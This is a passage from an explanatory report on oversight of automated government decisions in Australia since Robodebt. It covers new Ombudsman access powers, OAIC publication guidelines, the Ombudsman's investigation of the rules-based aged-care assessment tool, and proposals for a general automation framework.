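The results for the four open agencies are more worrying, because the reviewers concluded that none of them clearly explained how it used automation in its decisions. Services Australia, the former DHS, had a web page on automation and described three broad types that it used. The tax office had published an easy case study. The Guide's 2019 checklist already included publishing information about a system, so even the better agencies were only partly following that advice.

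One case in the review shows how a focus on AI can miss simpler systems. A regulator stated that it did not use AI in compliance or decision-making without human oversight, but its website did not disclose that a computer program calculated the fees in its online portal. Most automated decision-making in the federal government uses fairly simple rules of this kind, according to the Attorney-General's Department, and Robodebt did too.

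The OAIC followed up in July 2026 with new guidelines, *Part 13 Information Publication Scheme* (2026). Agencies should now publish the kinds of decisions they automate, the legislation that allows it, the type of system and any relevant policies. The underlying duty is legal. The Act also protects people from being disadvantaged by a rule that an agency should have published, if knowing about the rule would have let them lawfully avoid the disadvantage. This protection seems meant for people like Mr S, the security guard who accepted a correct annual figure without knowing how the system would use it.

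However, agencies will usually not have to publish the rules and algorithms behind a system. The OAIC says technical details may not help the public and may raise concerns about intellectual property, national security or fraud. But the crucial detail in Robodebt was the averaging rule, which can be explained in one sentence. Under the new guidelines, DHS would have had to disclose that a computer was calculating debts, but it might still have argued that it did not have to publish that rule.

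## What checks on automated government decisions have been added since Robodebt?

Since Robodebt, Parliament has required officials to help the Commonwealth Ombudsman and has given the office direct access to agencies' computer records. Both changes began on 15 February 2025. Australia still has no general law on how federal agencies may automate decisions, and no public body is responsible for auditing the systems they use.

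### Holmes's recommendations on the Ombudsman

The Royal Commission's recommendations 21.1 to 21.5 concerned the Ombudsman's investigations. The government accepted them, at least in principle, in November 2023.

| Recommendation | Failure in 2017 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21.1: Agency heads and staff must use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman | DHS and DSS gave incomplete answers to voluntary requests | Law since February 2025 |
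| 21.2: Agencies must help investigators get access to records, as they must for the Auditor-General | The office relied on agencies to find and choose documents | Law since February 2025, with remote access added |
| 21.3: An agency's lawyers oversee its response to an own-motion investigation | A DSS deputy secretary approved a reply that left out the 2014 legal advice | Accepted, but not part of the 2025 law |
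| 21.4: The Ombudsman keeps a log of communications with the agency | DHS officials tried to reshape the report through comments on drafts | Accepted, but not part of the 2025 law |
| 21.5: The Ombudsman's powers to have questions referred to the tribunal continue under its replacement | Glenn did not use those powers | Accepted; Parliament passed the new tribunal's Act in 2024 |

Oversight by lawyers would probably have helped more at DSS than at DHS. If DSS's lawyers had made the final decision instead of Serena Wilson, the Ombudsman might have received the 2014 advice six days earlier and without the false explanation. At DHS, the lawyers themselves chose which advices to send.

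A log would have recorded DHS's attempts to change the draft, but not necessarily why the office dropped its staff's conclusion on legality. Recommendation 21.5 keeps the referral powers but does not oblige a future Ombudsman to use them.

### How the 2025 Act works

Recommendations 21.1 and 21.2 became law through the Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025, which amends the Ombudsman Act. Under the new section 32, an agency's head must ensure that the agency uses its best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and each officer has a matching personal duty. Holmes had proposed these duties only for investigations. As Fellows explains, the government extended them to all the Ombudsman's functions, so they should also cover preliminary inquiries and later checks on whether an agency has carried out recommendations.

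The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards of conduct for federal staff, explains in *Enhanced oversight of the APS* that the duty may require staff to send everything that could reasonably be relevant, even if the Ombudsman did not specifically ask for it. DSS staff at first read the Ombudsman's 2017 request narrowly. The duty would now give them a legal reason to read such a request more broadly.

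The Act contains no penalty for breaching this duty. The commission warns that a breach may violate the public service's Code of Conduct, which can lead to sanctions. But agencies normally investigate their own staff under the Code, and a department that had misled the Ombudsman might be reluctant to investigate who was responsible.

The access powers do have a penalty. When the Ombudsman's staff enter an agency's premises, the person in charge must now provide reasonable facilities and assistance, and investigators may copy any record that may be relevant. According to Fellows, investigators no longer need to arrange a time for the visit. They must show written authority if asked.

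Section 14A adds a power for investigators to access an agency's electronic records remotely. They give the agency written notice that they intend to do so and for what period, and can then search and copy the records. The agency has to help, for example by lending them one of its devices. The power also covers contractors that deliver services for the government, and it applied to investigations already under way when the Act began.

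Failing to provide reasonable assistance is an offence, with a maximum fine of 10 penalty units, or $3,300 for an individual when the Act began. For remote access, the offence applies only to the head of the agency or a contractor. They have a defence if helping would pose an unacceptable risk to the security of the records or the computer system, though the government expected that investigators could then read the records in person. The Attorney-General can block access to particular material by certifying that disclosure would be against the public interest.

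With remote access to DSS's records in 2017, an investigator searching for "averaging" might have found the instructions for the 2014 legal advice without knowing that they existed or relying on an official to decide that they mattered.

What the Ombudsman can find depends on which records the agency opens. The government's explanatory memorandum for the bill suggested that agencies could partition their systems so that the Ombudsman saw only relevant information. Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, objected that his office had to decide what was relevant, according to *Introduction and key issues*, the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's report on the bill. He asked for the memorandum to state clearly that the power was for independent searches. With such a partition in place during the Robodebt investigation, DSS could have treated the 2014 instructions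 as irrelevant and kept them from investigators.

Anderson wanted remote access for cases in which his office doubted an agency's good faith, and did not expect to use it routinely. Some of the old problem therefore remains, because investigators have to become suspicious before they look. In 2017 the office did not use the stronger powers it already had, even after DSS gave it an incomplete answer.

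The committee received eight submissions and held no public hearing. Most submissions supported the aims of the bill. Civil Liberties Australia called the changes "piecemeal" because the Ombudsman still could not adjudicate a complaint and an agency could still refuse to change its decision. Matthew Groves, a law professor, replied that the bill was one part of a wider set of reforms that included the new tribunal and the revival of the Administrative Review Council, which produced the 2004 principles on automation. Groves is right that the bill should be judged alongside those reforms, but the objection still stands because neither the tribunal nor the council gives the Ombudsman the power to bind agencies.

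The Independent Tertiary Education Council Australia, which represents private education providers, had a narrower concern. The Ombudsman also handles complaints about some colleges, and the council feared that remote access to their records could prejudice investigations. Parliament still extended the power to the Ombudsman's roles in handling those complaints.

### The aged-care assessment tool

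The Ombudsman has been more direct about unlawful automation since Robodebt. In August 2025 the office found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support using automated processes. The title of the office's report ends with "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't", according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*.

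A harder case came in 2026, when the Ombudsman investigated the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has required assessors to use this tool for aged-care assessments since November 2025. An assessor visits or telephones an older person and records details about their health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm then sets the person's funding classification, and another sets their priority for Support at Home, the government's home-care program. The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool's classification method as a "rules-based algorithm". Like Robodebt, it applies fixed rules and does not need to learn from data.

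The assessor cannot change the classification, even if it looks clinically wrong. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department's early guidance promised an override, but the department removed it before the tool went live. The law now gives assessors no authority to substitute a different result. In Robodebt, by contrast, officials could have stopped averaging without changing the law, because the law had never allowed it.

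Liao reports 989 requests for review between November 2025 and mid-2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the previous assessment system. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them:

- It changed or set aside 132 decisions.
- It affirmed 92.
- Applicants withdrew 215 requests.
- It found that 102 had no legal standing.

The remaining 65 do not appear in the breakdown. Of the 224 decisions that the department affirmed or changed, it changed 59 per cent. People are more likely to request a review when a result looks wrong, so the tool's overall error rate is probably much lower. Even so, the department itself rejected a good number of results that its assessors had been unable to correct.

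Anderson's office published its findings on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the office found the department had administered the system unreasonably. Public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries led to a result, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". Anderson welcomed the information the department had published about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

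The department defended its preparation by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A Senate hearing had also revealed that the department had not trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The department's figures do not contradict this, since testing whether the questions work does not show whether the final funding decision is right.

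The investigation did not test the accuracy of the tool's clinical results. But unlike Glenn in 2017, the office did not vouch for the results, so the department cannot use the report to defend itself in the same way.

The Ombudsman's main recommendation was to change the law so that the officials who make the formal assessment decisions could replace the algorithm's result with their own when that result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. In that process, assessors can change the information they enter, but the algorithm still determines the funding. An assessor who thinks a result is wrong must therefore find an entry to change, even if the entries are correct and the fault is in how the algorithm weighs them.

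The department argues that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. This concern is reasonable, because two assessors with full discretion might treat similar people differently. But the Ombudsman proposed an override for particular circumstances, and the department could require written reasons and check how often each official used it. Consistency also does little for someone whose needs the standard questions miss. In June 2026 the government had to announce a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly rated their cases as less urgent than they were.

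The government has also promised a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

Senators have tried to go further. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged care spokesperson, introduced a private bill to let qualified assessors vary the tool's output. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a reassessment. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that by July 2026 the bill had passed the Senate but not the House of Representatives. In November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to allow an override in its interim report, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm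 Overhaul* (2026), which cautions that an override would not fix the scoring itself.

### Rules for automation in general

The aged-care tool went live without a general law on automation. In recommendation 17.1, Holmes had asked the government to consider legislating a consistent framework for automated government services. Under that framework, people affected should have a clear way to seek review, and agencies should explain on their websites, in plain language, how a system works. Agencies should also make business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. Recommendation 17.2 asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. Because both recommendations asked the government only to "consider" these steps, it could accept them without committing itself to a law or an auditor.

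The Attorney-General's Department then consulted the public on a framework in late 2024 and early 2025. In his January 2025 submission, Anderson argued that the law should ban agencies from using automated systems to make discretionary decisions. This goes further than the Ombudsman's own Guide, which only advises agencies to get outside legal advice first. Anderson considered an exception for agencies that could guarantee compliance with administrative law, but he doubted that any agency could give a meaningful and binding guarantee, or promise to put things right promptly if its system failed.

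He also wanted the safeguards to cover systems that only contribute to a decision. The official who signs off on a system's result may be unable to check how the system works, or may simply trust it, yet an agency might cite that sign-off to claim that the calculation does not directly affect anyone's rights. Anderson warned that a "human in the loop" can therefore be deceptive. The same problem could limit his remedy for aged care, because assessors with a power to override might rarely use it, particularly if it takes time or invites questions from a manager.

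The department's consultation paper suggested that full transparency might not always be possible or useful, since technical systems are hard to explain to the public. Anderson answered that an agency could give a short, accurate account of the information a system uses and the kind of rules it applies. He suggested that the law could prohibit the use of a system if it is too complex for an agency to give reasons for its decisions.

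Freedom-of-information law does not always give people access to an explanation of an automated decision. Anderson cited a 2022 New South Wales case about a program that calculated private rental subsidies. The tribunal found that the agency did not "hold" the information explaining the program because it belonged to an outside supplier, so a person who wanted to challenge the calculation could not get the explanation through the agency. Similar disputes could arise federally, since agencies buy many of their systems from companies. Anderson argued that if the government keeps rules and algorithms secret for commercial or security reasons, someone independent must be able to inspect them. He thought the framework should settle the question of oversight now instead of leaving recommendation 17.2 for later.

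In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies, as one of five priorities for AI safety. This is a firmer commitment than its 2023 response, but the government has not yet delivered the framework.

By contrast, another bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities, iTnews reported in July. The government's explanation of the bill defines these to include exercising a discretion, which Anderson had asked the government to prohibit. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, said the bill needed much better safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review. If Parliament authorises such systems one program at a time, a later general framework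 may have to make exceptions for them.

From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and private companies covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. Parliament added this duty to the Act in 2024 as Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9. It applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Such decisions include granting or refusing a government benefit. The policy must list the kinds of personal information these programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help people make.

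These disclosures are broad. Under the new principles, DHS would have had to state that a program used income information to make decisions about debts, but not that it averaged the income. People also cannot learn from a privacy policy whether a computer made the decision in their letter. Anderson had supported a separate duty to tell them.

Nobody yet has the auditing role that Holmes proposed. In the aged-care report, the Ombudsman found that the health department had not complied with recommendation 17.2, although one department could not readily create a body for the whole government. For now, oversight depends on bodies with wider responsibilities choosing to examine a particular system. The OAIC has looked at what agencies publish about automation, and the Australian National Audit Office lists the aged-care assessment system as a potential audit topic. The Ombudsman can investigate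 a system before anyone complains, but the aged-care investigation followed complaints about a tool already in use.
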